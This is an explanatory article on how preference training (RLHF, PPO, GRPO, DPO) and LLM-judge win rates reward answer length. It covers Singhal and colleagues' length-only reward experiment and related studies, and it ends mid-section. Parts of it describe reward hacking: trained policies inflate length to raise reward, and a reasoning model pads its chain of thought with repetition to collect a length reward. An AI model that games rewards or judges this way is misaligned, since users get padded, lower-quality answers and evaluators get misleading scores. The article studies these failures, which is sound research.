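# Training language models on answer length alone: how benchmark scores rise through biases that human and AI raters share

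## How preference training and win-rate benchmarks work

Preference training is a stage of chatbot development in which developers train a language model toward the answers that raters prefer. Most of the literature calls it reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A model trained only on web text continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question about the capital of France with more questions about capitals. Developers therefore first fine-tune it on example answers until it replies. The result is the starting model, also called the SFT model (for supervised fine-tuning). Preference training then targets qualities that nobody knows how to write down as a rule, such as clarity, tone or the right amount of detail.

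Raters' preferences are also used to evaluate the trained model. Developers often report a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a human or AI rater prefers the model's answer to another model's. Training and evaluation then depend on the same kind of judgment, so if raters favor a feature for poor reasons, training can make the feature more common in the model's answers and raise its score. The clearest example is a preference for long answers.

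OpenAI's InstructGPT set the standard recipe in 2022. It used roughly 10,000 examples for fine-tuning, comparisons of answers to 33,000 prompts, and another 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025).

### From one comparison to a reward

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) prints two answers to a question about the health benefits of regular exercise. The short one has ten words: "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress." The long one uses 41 words to describe the same three benefits. It mentions cortisol levels and jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day, and it calls stronger muscles "muscular fortification".

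Suppose a rater sees both answers and picks the long one. The dataset gains a preference pair, which records the question $x$, the preferred answer $y^+$ and the rejected answer $y^-$, but not the reason for the choice. A rater who wanted the 30-minute figure and a rater who felt that the longer text looked more thorough would produce identical data. Raters can also rank several answers at once. For InstructGPT, they ranked between four and nine per prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

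A reward model learns from many thousands of such pairs. It is usually a copy of the starting model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, $R(x,y)$, for an answer $y$ to a question $x$. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links these numbers to the raters' choices:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_1)}}{e^{R(x,y_1)} + e^{R(x,y_2)}}$$

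The left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$. If the reward model scores the long exercise answer 1.2 and the short one 0.4, then $e^{1.2}$ is about 3.32 and $e^{0.4}$ about 1.49, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers the long answer is 3.32 / (3.32 + 1.49), or 69%. The prediction depends only on the gap of 0.8, so scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would also give 69%.

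Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. In this example, the loss is 0.37 if the rater chose the long answer and 1.17 if the rater chose the short one. Training adjusts the scores more in the second case.

Suppose 60 out of 100 raters choose the long answer in pairs like this one, and length is the only difference the reward model can detect. The loss is lowest when the model scores the long answer $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, higher than the short one. Training therefore turns the raters' preference into a fixed bonus for the long answer.

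### The objective and its penalty

The language model that developers now train to raise the reward goes by the name of policy. In the notation of Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, whose experiment with a reward for length alone comes next, training maximises

$$R(x,y) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

averaged over many questions $x$ and over the answers $y$ that the policy writes. Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability for the starting model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two are: it is the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}})$ over the policy's own answers, zero when the two models behave alike and large when the policy favours answers that the starting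 model hardly ever gave. The number $\lambda$ sets the price of moving away. Developers include this KL penalty because a reward model is only a stand-in for raters. A policy that chases its scores without restraint tends to end up with text that scores well and reads badly.

Even with the penalty, a mild preference among raters can become a near-certainty in the model's output. In a toy case, only the two exercise answers exist and the starting model writes each half the time. Lambert derives the best possible policy under this objective, which multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{R/\lambda}$ and rescales. With $\lambda = 1$ and a reward gap of 0.41, the policy writes the long answer 60% of the time, the same rate at which raters prefer it. Singhal and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.04 in their standard runs. With that value, the odds in favour of the long answer in the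 toy case are 1.5 to the power of 25, or about 25,000 to one.

Always writing the long answer raises the average reward by 0.20, while the penalty for it is 0.04 times $\ln 2$, or about 0.03. Real training stops well short of the theoretical optimum, and real answers differ in more than length. But training still pushes in this direction, and a 60–40 preference for longer answers among raters can produce a policy that almost always writes them.

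### PPO, GRPO, DPO and best-of-n

Developers have several ways of putting preferences to work, and a lean in the data can get through all of them.

The early successes used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and another network estimates the expected score. Training then makes the answer's tokens (words or pieces of words) more probable if the score was above the estimate and less probable if it was below. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any token's probability by much in a single round.

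Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the extra network. The policy writes a group of answers to the same question, and each one counts as good or bad relative to the others. If the longer answers score higher, training makes all their tokens more probable, including the padding.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the recorded pairs, without a separate reward model or newly generated answers. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting model. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry model with the reward written in terms of the policy's own probabilities, so the policy directly learns any bias in the pairs.

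In best-of-n selection, the model writes n answers, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one, without any change to the model's weights.

Preference training has since become one stage among several. Tülu 3 (2024), an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, uses about a million preference pairs, followed by reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek went further with R1, doing most of the reinforcement learning on checkable reasoning problems and mixing in preference reward models at the end for general requests. Raters' impressions matter less when answers can be checked, but developers still depend on preferences for requests with no answer key, such as a question about the benefits of exercise.

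### Model judges and win rates

A model judge is a language model that receives a question, two answers and instructions for choosing between them. Lambert reproduces an influential set of instructions, written for the chat benchmark MT-Bench. They list depth and level of detail among the criteria, but also include the line "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation." Since detail takes words, a judge that rewards it risks letting length influence its choice.

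The verdicts add up to a win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, define it for a model $m$ against a baseline model $b$ as

$$\text{winrate}(m,b) = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[f(z_m, z_b, x)\big]$$

where $z_m$ and $z_b$ are the two models' answers to question $x$, $f$ is the judge's verdict (1 if $m$ wins, 0 if $b$ wins, or a probability in between), and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over the questions. A model that wins 120 of 200 comparisons has a win rate of 60%. Swapping the two models turns 60% into 40%, and a model compared with itself gets 50%. The figure tells a reader how often one answer came out ahead. It carries no information about why, or by how much. Some judges favour whichever answer they see first, so careful set-ups randomise the order, or ask twice with the order reversed and count a contradiction as a tie.

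Developers use AI judges instead of people mainly because they cost less. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) reported that one evaluation cost about $0.001 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and about $0.015 with Claude Sonnet 4, in a set-up that asked each judge twice. At those prices, a thousand comparisons would cost about $1 to $15. Human evaluation is slower, more expensive and hard to reproduce. Dubois and colleagues consider live human voting, such as that collected by the website Chatbot Arena, too costly for developers who want to evaluate each of the many versions of a model they train. They maintain AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark that cheaply approximates such voting.

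Researchers have quickly adopted language models as judges. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,334 papers on text generation from four conference series between 2020 and 2025. Fewer than 1% of the papers used a model judge before 2023. In 2025 the share was 46%, while human evaluation had declined from 51% to 43%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked the judge's verdicts against human ones. The team used language models to classify the papers, and in a sample of 110, the models agreed with human readers about judge use 95% of the time.

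A separate count, based on figures in *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), shows the same trend. The share of papers on longer texts that included some human evaluation fell from 61% in 2023 to 43% in 2025. Both counts cover conference papers and exclude companies' in-house evaluations.

### Where one preference can enter three times

Suppose that the extra words in the long answers from the 60–40 example are worth nothing. The preference for long answers still enters the training labels, because 60 pairs in 100 record the long answer as better. The reward model learns to score long answers higher, and the policy learns to write them. A judge then compares the new policy with the starting model. If the judge has the same preference, the new policy gets a win rate of 60%, rather than the 50% it would get from a judge without that preference, even though none of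 its answers has improved in substance.

Asking people to check the AI judge may not reveal its bias. If they share the bias, they will agree with the judge, and their agreement will look like confirmation. This makes a shared bias harder to find than one that only the judge has.

Bharadwaj and colleagues give a real example that involves bulleted lists rather than length. They examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset that developers use to train widely used reward models. When only one answer had a list, human raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. On new pairs built to differ mainly in format, the preference models they tested chose the list 89.5% of the time. The reward models disagreed with the majority of a new group of human raters on only about 15% of these pairs, the lowest rate for any feature in the study. This agreement is equally consistent with lists being easier to read and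 with people and models sharing a bias towards them.

The stages also overlap in practice. A reward model and a model judge both evaluate answers, one with a score and the other with a verdict, and the same kind of language model can fill either role. Models now supply many of the preference labels too. Lambert notes that most of the popular datasets for DPO and related methods contain preferences from a leading model, with no human rater. One model's preferences may therefore shape both the training labels and the later benchmark verdicts.

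### Why length is a hard case

Favouring longer answers is harder to condemn as a bias than favouring whichever answer appears first on the screen, because a longer answer may contain more of what the user asked for. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that output length may be legitimate to optimise in so far as it goes with more information. A reward model that gives longer answers higher scores could be responding to completeness or only to word count, and the two often rise together in ordinary preference data.

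Soumik used two sets of answer pairs to separate the effect of length from that of content. In the first set, of 50 pairs, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and an unbiased judge should have called a tie. In the second, of 25 pairs, one answer was a truncated copy of the other, so the longer one was more complete.

The five judges, all models from 2024 and 2025, differed in how often they preferred the longer answer in the padded pairs. Soumik's bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter. Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, while GPT-4o (−0.04) and Claude Sonnet 4 (−0.12) slightly favored the concise version. On the truncated pairs, all five picked the complete answer between 88% and 100% of the time. A test that used only truncated pairs would have missed Llama's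 bias, because the longer answer in those pairs was also the better one.

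## The 2023 experiment that rewarded length alone

Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward model with a formula based only on the number of tokens in an answer. On three datasets, length-only training reached win rates of 56%, 59% and 64% against the starting model, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for standard training.

The idea came from their earlier runs, in which standard training had lengthened the answers on every dataset. On two of the datasets, most of the rise in reward came from the added length. Model judges still preferred the trained models to the starting ones. If the policies had mostly learned to write longer answers from the learned reward, then rewarding only length should produce a similar win rate.

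### Models, questions and judges

All the runs used Llama-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters that Meta released in 2023. Singhal and colleagues started from publicly available models and trained a small set of added weights with PPO, keeping $\lambda$ at 0.04 for both rewards. A standard run took about 16 hours on two graphics processors.

The three datasets differ in where their preference labels come from. WebGPT has 19,600 comparisons in which people chose between two long-form answers to a general question. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from Stack Exchange's technical forums, and the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. RLCD has 40,000 pairs from conversations with an assistant, and no person compared the answers. A language model wrote both, with an added instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs" for the one that would count as worse. Only the standard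 runs use these labels, because the length-based formula doesn't need them.

For the evaluation, each model answered 500 questions per dataset, none of which had been used in training. A panel from AlpacaFarm, a 2023 framework for simulating human feedback, then compared the answers with those of the starting model. The panel consists of 12 simulated annotators, each of which is a request to one of three OpenAI models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo or the older text-davinci-003). Because the annotators share so few models, they are much less independent than 12 people would be. A comparison on 500 questions cost about $17.50.

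### The reward formula

The length-only reward for an answer $y$ is

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

where $\mathrm{len}(y)$ is the number of tokens and $L$ is a target length. The reward rises in a straight line from 0 for an empty answer to 1 at the target, then falls at the same rate and reaches 0 again at twice the target. The question does not appear in the formula. A correct answer and a string of nonsense with the same number of tokens get the same reward.

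For WebGPT the target was 156 tokens:

| Answer length | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 1 − 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 118 tokens | 1 − 0.24 | 0.76 |
| 156 tokens | 1 − 0 | 1.00 |
| 230 tokens | 1 − 0.47 | 0.53 |

On WebGPT questions, the starting model's answers averaged 100 tokens and the standard PPO model's averaged 230. Under this formula, a 230-token answer would have received a lower reward than a 100-token answer.

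Singhal and colleagues set the target at 120 tokens for RLCD and 250 for Stack because they had found that these values let answers grow without becoming too long. The formula therefore contains one human judgement about quality, a sensible length for each kind of question. On WebGPT, they also capped answers during training at 156 tokens, the same as the target, so the falling half of the formula never applied and every extra token raised the reward.

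### Lengths and win rates

Singhal and colleagues added two comparisons to the main one. In the first, they trained with the length-only reward but set the KL penalty to zero. In the second, they did no training, but had the starting model write eight answers to each question and kept the longest. The table gives the average length in tokens and the win rate against the starting model.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
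|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100 tokens, 50% | 203 tokens, 50% | 59 tokens, 50% |
| Standard PPO | 230 tokens, 58% | 257 tokens, 58% | 94 tokens, 63% |
| Length-only PPO | 118 tokens, 56% | 252 tokens, 59% | 98 tokens, 64% |
| Length-only PPO, no KL penalty | 167 tokens, 53% | 248 tokens, 58% | 163 tokens, 51% |
| Longest of 8 answers | 141 tokens, 48% | 249 tokens, 57% | 117 tokens, 52% |

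A different sample of 500 questions would have given slightly different win rates. The standard error of a win rate $p$ on $n$ questions is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is about 2.2 percentage points for $p$ near 0.5 and $n = 500$. The standard error of the difference between two such win rates is about 3 points if the two are independent. Length-only and standard PPO differ by 2, 1 and 1 points, which could easily be due to chance. Their advantages over the starting model are less likely to be due to chance. Even the smallest, 6 points on WebGPT, is more than two and a half standard errors, and Singhal and colleagues found all six advantages statistically significant.

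The two rewards may still differ in quality even though the gaps are within the noise. With an error of 3 points, a real difference of 4 or 5 points could easily go undetected. The significance tests also resample only the test answers, so they do not measure how much the win rate would have changed if the team had repeated the training with a different random seed.

In the first version of their paper, Singhal and colleagues also had the panel compare the length-only model's answers directly with those of the standard PPO model. The length-only model won 48% of the time on WebGPT, 48% on RLCD and 43% on Stack. The first two results are again within noise of an even split. The Stack result is 7 points below 50%, or about three standard errors.

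So on the technical questions from Stack, the panel preferred standard training, even though both models had beaten the starting model about equally often (59% to 58%). This is possible because two models can beat a third on the same share of questions while one of them writes better answers than the other. Length cannot explain the preference, since the answers averaged 252 and 257 tokens. Training on the learned reward apparently gave the policy some other quality that the judges valued.

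### Whether the judges simply preferred longer text

The most obvious explanation for the whole result is that the judges preferred longer answers and the length-only model wrote them. This fits the figures well on Stack, where all four methods produced answers of 248 to 257 tokens and won between 57% and 59% of comparisons with the starting model. Picking the longest of eight answers produced nearly the whole gain without changing the model.

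Length alone does not explain the verdicts on the other two datasets well, because the longer answers won less often. On WebGPT, the longest-of-8 answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48%, while the length-only model's answers averaged 118 and won 56%. On RLCD, the longest-of-8 answers averaged 117 tokens and won 52%, while the length-only model's answers averaged 98 and won 64%. The WebGPT gap in win rate is about two and a half standard errors and the RLCD gap nearly four, so neither is likely to be due to chance.

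The WebGPT results are also hard to explain by length alone. Length-only training added 18 tokens to the average answer and 6 points to the win rate, while standard training added 130 tokens and 8 points. Singhal and colleagues conclude that length-only training changed the answers qualitatively as well as making them longer.

These comparisons rule out a judge that always picks the longer text, but not one that gives some credit for length and also marks down bad writing. The longest of eight answers may well have strayed from the question or failed to stop. A judge could reject such answers and still favour the longer of two fluent ones. Padded pairs like Soumik's, in which both answers have the same content, would better separate the effect of length from that of writing quality.

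Singhal and colleagues print sample answers, labelled as coming from before and after PPO, that show why a single verdict is hard to interpret. One WebGPT question asks which of four mixtures a strong magnet will separate. The starting model chose paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO, the model correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then continued for about 150 words, discussing each of the wrong options and falsely claiming that a magnetic force between the two metals makes them separate. A judge should prefer the second answer because it picks the right option, but a judge that favoured longer answers would also prefer it.

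In another sample, the longer answer has no such merit. Asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the starting model credited muscle memory in one sentence. The trained model began with muscle control, added safety, medical conditions and lifestyle changes, and then concluded that it was mostly a matter of choice and comfort, which undercuts its opening.

### The KL penalty as an explanation

If length-only training did improve the answers, it must have done so indirectly, because the reward formula ignored their content. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty was responsible. In their account, repetitive or broken text would have moved the policy far from the starting model and incurred a large penalty, whereas more descriptive answers added length with a smaller one.

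The arithmetic of the objective shows how this could work. On WebGPT, each extra token adds 1/156, or about 0.0064, to the reward. Suppose the starting model would end its answer at a certain point nine times out of ten. A policy that always continues there adds $\ln 10$, or 2.3, to the divergence, which lowers the objective by 0.09 at $\lambda = 0.04$. Fifteen more tokens make up for that. Adding a sentence can therefore raise the objective, provided that the starting model might plausibly have written it. Always adding a word that the starting model would use there one time in a thousand lowers the objective, because the penalty is 0.28 and the reward is only 0.0064.

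The results without the penalty support the same conclusion, but only RLCD provides much evidence for it. On RLCD, removing the penalty reduced the win rate from 64% to 51%, almost eliminating the gain. The win rate fell by 3 points on WebGPT, which is within noise, and by 1 point on Stack.

Even the RLCD result has another possible explanation. The judges may have been reacting to overlong answers from a training run that had gone wrong, whether or not those answers were repetitive. Without the penalty, answers averaged 163 tokens, well past the target of 120. Under the formula, an answer of that length earns 0.64, while one of 98 tokens, the average with the penalty, earns 0.82. The run without the penalty therefore seems to have done worse even on the length reward it was supposed to maximise.

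Singhal and colleagues offered the explanation as a hypothesis but did not test it directly. A test would have to measure repetition and detail in the answers, ideally in models with different penalties but the same average answer length. It would also have to check that the starting model gives repetitive text a low probability. Singhal and colleagues also generated their test answers with a setting that discourages repeated words, which would have suppressed some of the repetition that the hypothesis predicts.

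Later work on reasoning models shows that a policy can collect a length reward through repetition, which supports one half of the idea. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes training a version of Llama 3.1-8B with a reward that depended partly on the length of its written reasoning. With enough training, the model lengthened its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself, without learning to solve them. A penalty on repeated word sequences reduced the problem, but this does not show that a KL penalty is enough to prevent it.

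### Two versions and two readings

Singhal and colleagues posted the paper on 5 October 2023 and a revised version on 10 July 2024, after the Conference on Language Modeling had accepted it. Both versions report the same lengths and win rates against the starting model. The revision adds the significance tests and the KL hypothesis but drops the direct comparison with standard PPO, including the 43% figure for Stack, which is the clearest sign in the experiment that a learned reward can beat a length formula.

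The target length for Stack also changed, from 200 tokens to 250. The first figure was probably a mistake, because the starting model already averaged 203 tokens on Stack. A target of 200 would not have rewarded longer answers, yet the policy's answers grew to 252 tokens.

The larger difference is in how the team interpreted the result. In the first version, they suggested that people and models such as GPT-4 might be biased towards longer answers, or that optimising for length might itself improve the answers. They wrote that the experiment did not necessarily reveal flaws in the preference judgements, since answers of the right length are often more informative and useful.

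The revision is more critical. Singhal and colleagues argue that reward models fail to convincingly outperform a simple rule, and that this result casts doubt on progress researchers had reported with popular metrics. They also warn that the AlpacaFarm panel may have length biases, and say they therefore gave more weight to other measures elsewhere in the paper. For the length-only models, however, the panel's verdicts are the only measure of quality they report.

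The criticism of the reward models is the better supported of the two. A learned reward that needs thousands of labelled pairs ought to beat a formula with one adjustable number, but on WebGPT and RLCD the experiment detected no such advantage. This holds whether or not the judges were biased. The experiment provides much weaker evidence about whether either trained model was better for users than the starting model, because judges with a length bias and judges who correctly rewarded fuller answers could have produced the same win rates.

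### How far the result extends

The experiment used small models, public preference data and a broad goal of helpfulness. In the first version of their paper, Singhal and colleagues cautioned that the findings might not apply to larger proprietary models, to developers with much more extensive preference data, or to goals such as harmlessness. As of October 2026, no one appears to have directly replicated the experiment on newer models or published a study in which people rated the answers of a model trained on length alone.

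Preference training with learned rewards can still lengthen the answers of newer models. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that standard GRPO training doubled the average answer length of Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on one chat benchmark. This result does not show whether a reward based on length alone would match learned rewards today.

The most similar recent experiment is in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which trained models on maths problems without any signal of whether their answers were right. A solution earned one point if its final answer was in a valid mathematical format, and up to one more for its length. The length reward was highest at half the maximum length and fell off on both sides. Because a badly formatted solution could not earn a positive reward, whatever its length, the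 experiment tested format and length together rather than length alone.

Unlike the 2023 experiment, this one used test problems with known answers, so a judge's taste could not affect the scores. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 36.6% on three sets of problems before training. It reached 53.0% when trained with a reward for correctness and 56.8% with a reward for format and length. Across six models from different families, the average accuracy after format-and-length training was 92% to 107% of the accuracy after training on correctness.

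The format part of the reward accounted for most of the gain. On its own it took the 7B model to 51.6%. Adding the length part raised that score by another 5.2 points, but it added only 0.1 points on the largest model, which has 72 billion parameters. The 3.8-point lead over correctness training also depends heavily on a few answers. One of the three test sets, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, and two extra correct answers there account for more than half of the lead.

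Xin and colleagues conclude that training of this kind mostly brings out abilities that the model already has. A crude reward can therefore lead to a real improvement, so the crude formula in the length-only experiment does not prove that the judges were fooled. The maths results also show that extra length does not always help. When they removed the penalty on long solutions, the solutions quickly grew to the length limit and were cut off.

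### Fine-tuning on the 1,000 longest answers

Length can also be used to choose training data. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) did this in *Long Is More for Alignment*, prompted partly by the work of Singhal and colleagues. They took Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers from an OpenAI model, kept only the 1,000 examples with the longest answers, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on them. They used no preference training or reward, so the model only imitated long answers that the OpenAI model had written as genuine attempts to follow the instructions. Zhao and colleagues expected long answers to contain more information and to be harder to memorise.

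They compared the resulting model with models fine-tuned on all of Alpaca, on AlpaGasus (here, the 1,000 Alpaca examples that GPT-3.5 Turbo had scored highest) and on LIMA (1,000 examples that researchers had selected from online forums or written by hand). GPT-4 judged the models' answers to 1,030 new instructions. The model trained on the longest examples wrote 225 tokens on average.

| Opponent's training data | Opponent's average answer | Longest-1,000 wins | Ties | Losses |
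|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 52,000 Alpaca examples | 86 tokens | 72.4% | 12.4% | 15.2% |
| AlpaGasus, 1,000 examples | 100 tokens | 67.7% | 16.5% | 15.8% |
| LIMA, 1,000 examples | 212 tokens | 46.3% | 25.4% | 28.3% |

A second judge, Google's PaLM 2, gave similar results. The margin shrinks as the opponent's answers get longer. A length bias would produce this pattern, but it would also appear if LIMA were the best of the three alternatives.

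Zhao and colleagues deny that length alone explains their result, and they first point to their comparison with LIMA. The two models wrote answers of nearly equal length, but GPT-4 preferred the answers from Zhao's model. LIMA's training examples were also about twice as long as those Zhao and colleagues selected, so training on long examples is not enough to produce a high win rate.

They then lengthened the opponents' answers by preventing the models from stopping before 150 tokens. The model trained on all of Alpaca now wrote 199 tokens, against 202 for the model trained on the longest examples, but still lost 66.3% of comparisons and won 17.4%. Most of the advantage therefore remained at equal length. But forcing a model to continue past its natural stopping point is likely to produce worse text, the same weakness as in the longest-of-8 test. Asking for a different length in the prompt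 is fairer, and Zhao and colleagues did this with another base model, Mistral-7B. When they asked the full-Alpaca model for more paragraphs, it wrote 197 tokens, against 184 for the model trained on the longest examples. GPT-4 still preferred the model trained on the longest examples in 56.3% of comparisons and the full-Alpaca model in 23.2%.

Zhao and colleagues also trained a model on a version of the dataset that GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewritten for style and detail. When they raised the model's limit on answer length, its average answer grew by 38%, but its win rate on AlpacaEval fell only from 7.88% to 7.83%. Over most of the fine-tuning, answers became shorter while the win rate rose.

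Human raters also compared answers to 100 instructions from the longest-1,000 model and the full-Alpaca model, and the first won 71.0% of 425 judgements. This is the nearest thing to a human check on a length-based method, but it tested selecting training data by length, not rewarding length. Raters were asked to ignore length and an engaging tone, but length may still have influenced them, since one model's answers were more than twice as long as the other's across the evaluation instructions as a whole.

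Zhao and colleagues consider all this conclusive evidence that length bias in the judges did not cause their results. The equal-length comparisons do make it unlikely that bias fully explains them. But the longest-1,000 rule is less reliable than the headline suggests. With the larger Llama-2-13B as the base, the model trained on LIMA won 44.3% of comparisons and the longest-1,000 model won 36.2%.

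Results were also more mixed on tests with known answers. On four multiple-choice benchmarks, Llama-2-7B averaged 53.1% before fine-tuning and 54.1% after training on the 1,000 longest examples. It averaged 54.4% after training on AlpaGasus and 55.9% after training on LIMA. Training on a rewritten version of the longest examples gave the highest average, 56.4%, but that improvement came from the rewriting as well as the selection by length. GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the unrewritten longest examples to the LIMA model, even though the LIMA model answered more benchmark questions correctly.

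## Why learned reward models favoured long answers

The length-only reward nearly matched the learned rewards in 2023 largely because the learned rewards tracked length. Singhal and colleagues found that their reward models gave clearly higher scores to longer answers on all three datasets, although the preference data favoured longer answers only mildly. Newer reward models seem to depend less on length, and several of them give correct answers lower scores when they are long-winded.

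### Non-length reward gain

Preference training can raise the average reward by making answers of the same length score better, or by making the policy produce more of the long answers that the reward model already scores highly. Singhal and colleagues separated these two effects with a measure they call non-length reward gain (NRG).

They sorted the answers of the starting model and the trained policy into buckets 20 tokens wide. In each bucket they subtracted the starting model's average reward from the policy's, then averaged these differences, giving more weight to buckets with more answers:

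$$\mathrm{NRG} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\bar{R}_b^{\,\text{policy}} - \bar{R}_b^{\,\text{start}}\right)$$

Here $\bar{R}_b$ is a model's average reward in bucket $b$, $n_b$ is the number of answers in that bucket from both models together, and $N$ is the total number of answers.

Suppose that each model writes 100 answers and that they all fall into two buckets:

| Bucket | Starting model | Trained policy | Gain within the bucket |
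|---|---|---|---|
| 100–119 tokens | 90 answers, average reward 0.0 | 30 answers, average reward 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 200–219 tokens | 10 answers, average reward 1.0 | 70 answers, average reward 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Both | average reward 0.10 | average reward 0.87 | |

The reward rises by 0.77 overall. The short bucket holds 120 of the 200 answers and the long one holds 80, so the NRG is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.14. That is 18% of the total gain, and the other 82% comes from the policy writing long answers more often.

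In the standard PPO runs, 2.0% of the reward gain on WebGPT was not due to length, compared with 27.2% on RLCD and 53.4% on Stack. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82, but only by 0.02 among answers of similar length.

The 2.0% is imprecise because standard training lengthened the average WebGPT answer from 100 tokens to 230, so few buckets contained many answers from both models. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the trained model's answers closer to the original length. The share of the gain that length did not explain was then 15.1% on WebGPT, 19.1% on RLCD and 56.5% on Stack, so length still accounted for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD.

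The share may be higher on Stack partly because the policy could not gain much by writing longer answers. The starting model already averaged 203 tokens there, and the team capped answers at 256. Singhal and colleagues also suggest that technical questions may depend more on qualities other than length.

A low share does not prove that the extra words were useless, since NRG measures only where the reward came from.

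### A mild imbalance in the data and a strong correlation in the models

To find out whether the reward models' bias towards length came from the preference labels, Singhal and colleagues calculated how often the longer answer in a pair was labelled as the better one. A result of 50% would mean that the labels had no bias towards length. They also had a model write eight answers to each question, and calculated the correlation between length and reward within each set.

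| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer is preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Pairs in which the reward model picks the preferred answer | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Average correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

A correlation of 0.72 means length accounts for roughly half of the variation in reward among answers to the same question (0.72 squared is 0.52). WebGPT has the mildest imbalance in its labels but the strongest correlation in its reward model.

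The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. In the earlier 60–40 example, a reward model that could detect only length learned a bonus of 0.41 for the longer answer. Trained on the WebGPT labels, such a model would learn a smaller bonus, 0.23, but its scores would still depend entirely on length. The correlation weakens only as the model learns to recognise other qualities. The WebGPT reward model had apparently learned few of them, since it was only 6 points more accurate than always picking the longer answer.

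Singhal and colleagues increased the reward model from 7 billion to 13 billion parameters, but this improved accuracy only slightly and did not solve the problem.

Bharadwaj and colleagues found a similar amplification in more recent reward models. They rewrote answers to exaggerate one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Averaged over the five, people slightly disliked the exaggerated features (a correlation of −0.12 between the feature and their choices), while a reward model favoured them (+0.36). The effect was modest for length, with the models they tested choosing the padded answer in 60.1% of pairs.

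### What the reward models learned from

Singhal and colleagues then looked at which training pairs the reward models had learned. They trained each model for five passes over the data and recorded how far it scored the preferred answer above the rejected one. They averaged this gap for each pair, leaving out the noisy first pass, to measure the model's confidence. A large positive value means that the model scored the preferred answer well above the rejected one, and a large negative value means the reverse.

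Most pairs had a confidence near zero, so the models had learned little from most of the data. The team then grouped the pairs by confidence and found that the share in which the longer answer was preferred rose steadily with confidence. The preferred answer was usually the longer one when a model was confidently right and the shorter one when it was confidently wrong, so the models usually chose the longer answer in both cases. The pattern was clearest on WebGPT.

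Singhal and colleagues conclude that the models may have relied too much on a small set of easy pairs in which the longer answer wins. The pattern shows that the models' confident predictions followed length, but it is weaker evidence of why they did. Any model that scores by length, for whatever reason, would be confidently right on pairs where the longer answer wins and confidently wrong on the rest.

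Removing pairs from the training data is a better test of the cause, and the results were mixed. Training on about half of the pairs, selected by confidence, reduced the correlation with length from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack, but only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT and from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD. When the team removed the easiest pairs from RLCD, the model became less confident about the remaining ones, and the team thought it relied more on length. This suggests that the easy pairs are only part of the cause. The models also seem to rely on length when the labels contain no clearer pattern.

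### Harmlessness and DPO

A reward model does not have to favour long answers. Singhal and colleagues trained one on Anthropic's data about which answers are less harmful, and its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length. A short refusal is often the safest reply, so this model's shortcut was to favour short answers. PPO with this reward did not lengthen the answers. However, the model was no more accurate than the other reward models, at 68%, and the policy's answers eventually looked strange.

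DPO has no separate reward model, but it also lengthened the average answer, from 100 tokens to 164 on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. The increases on WebGPT and RLCD were much smaller than with PPO. On all three datasets, the DPO models were less accurate than the reward models at predicting which answer people had preferred.

### The fixes that Singhal and colleagues tried

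Some of the fixes changed how the policy was trained:

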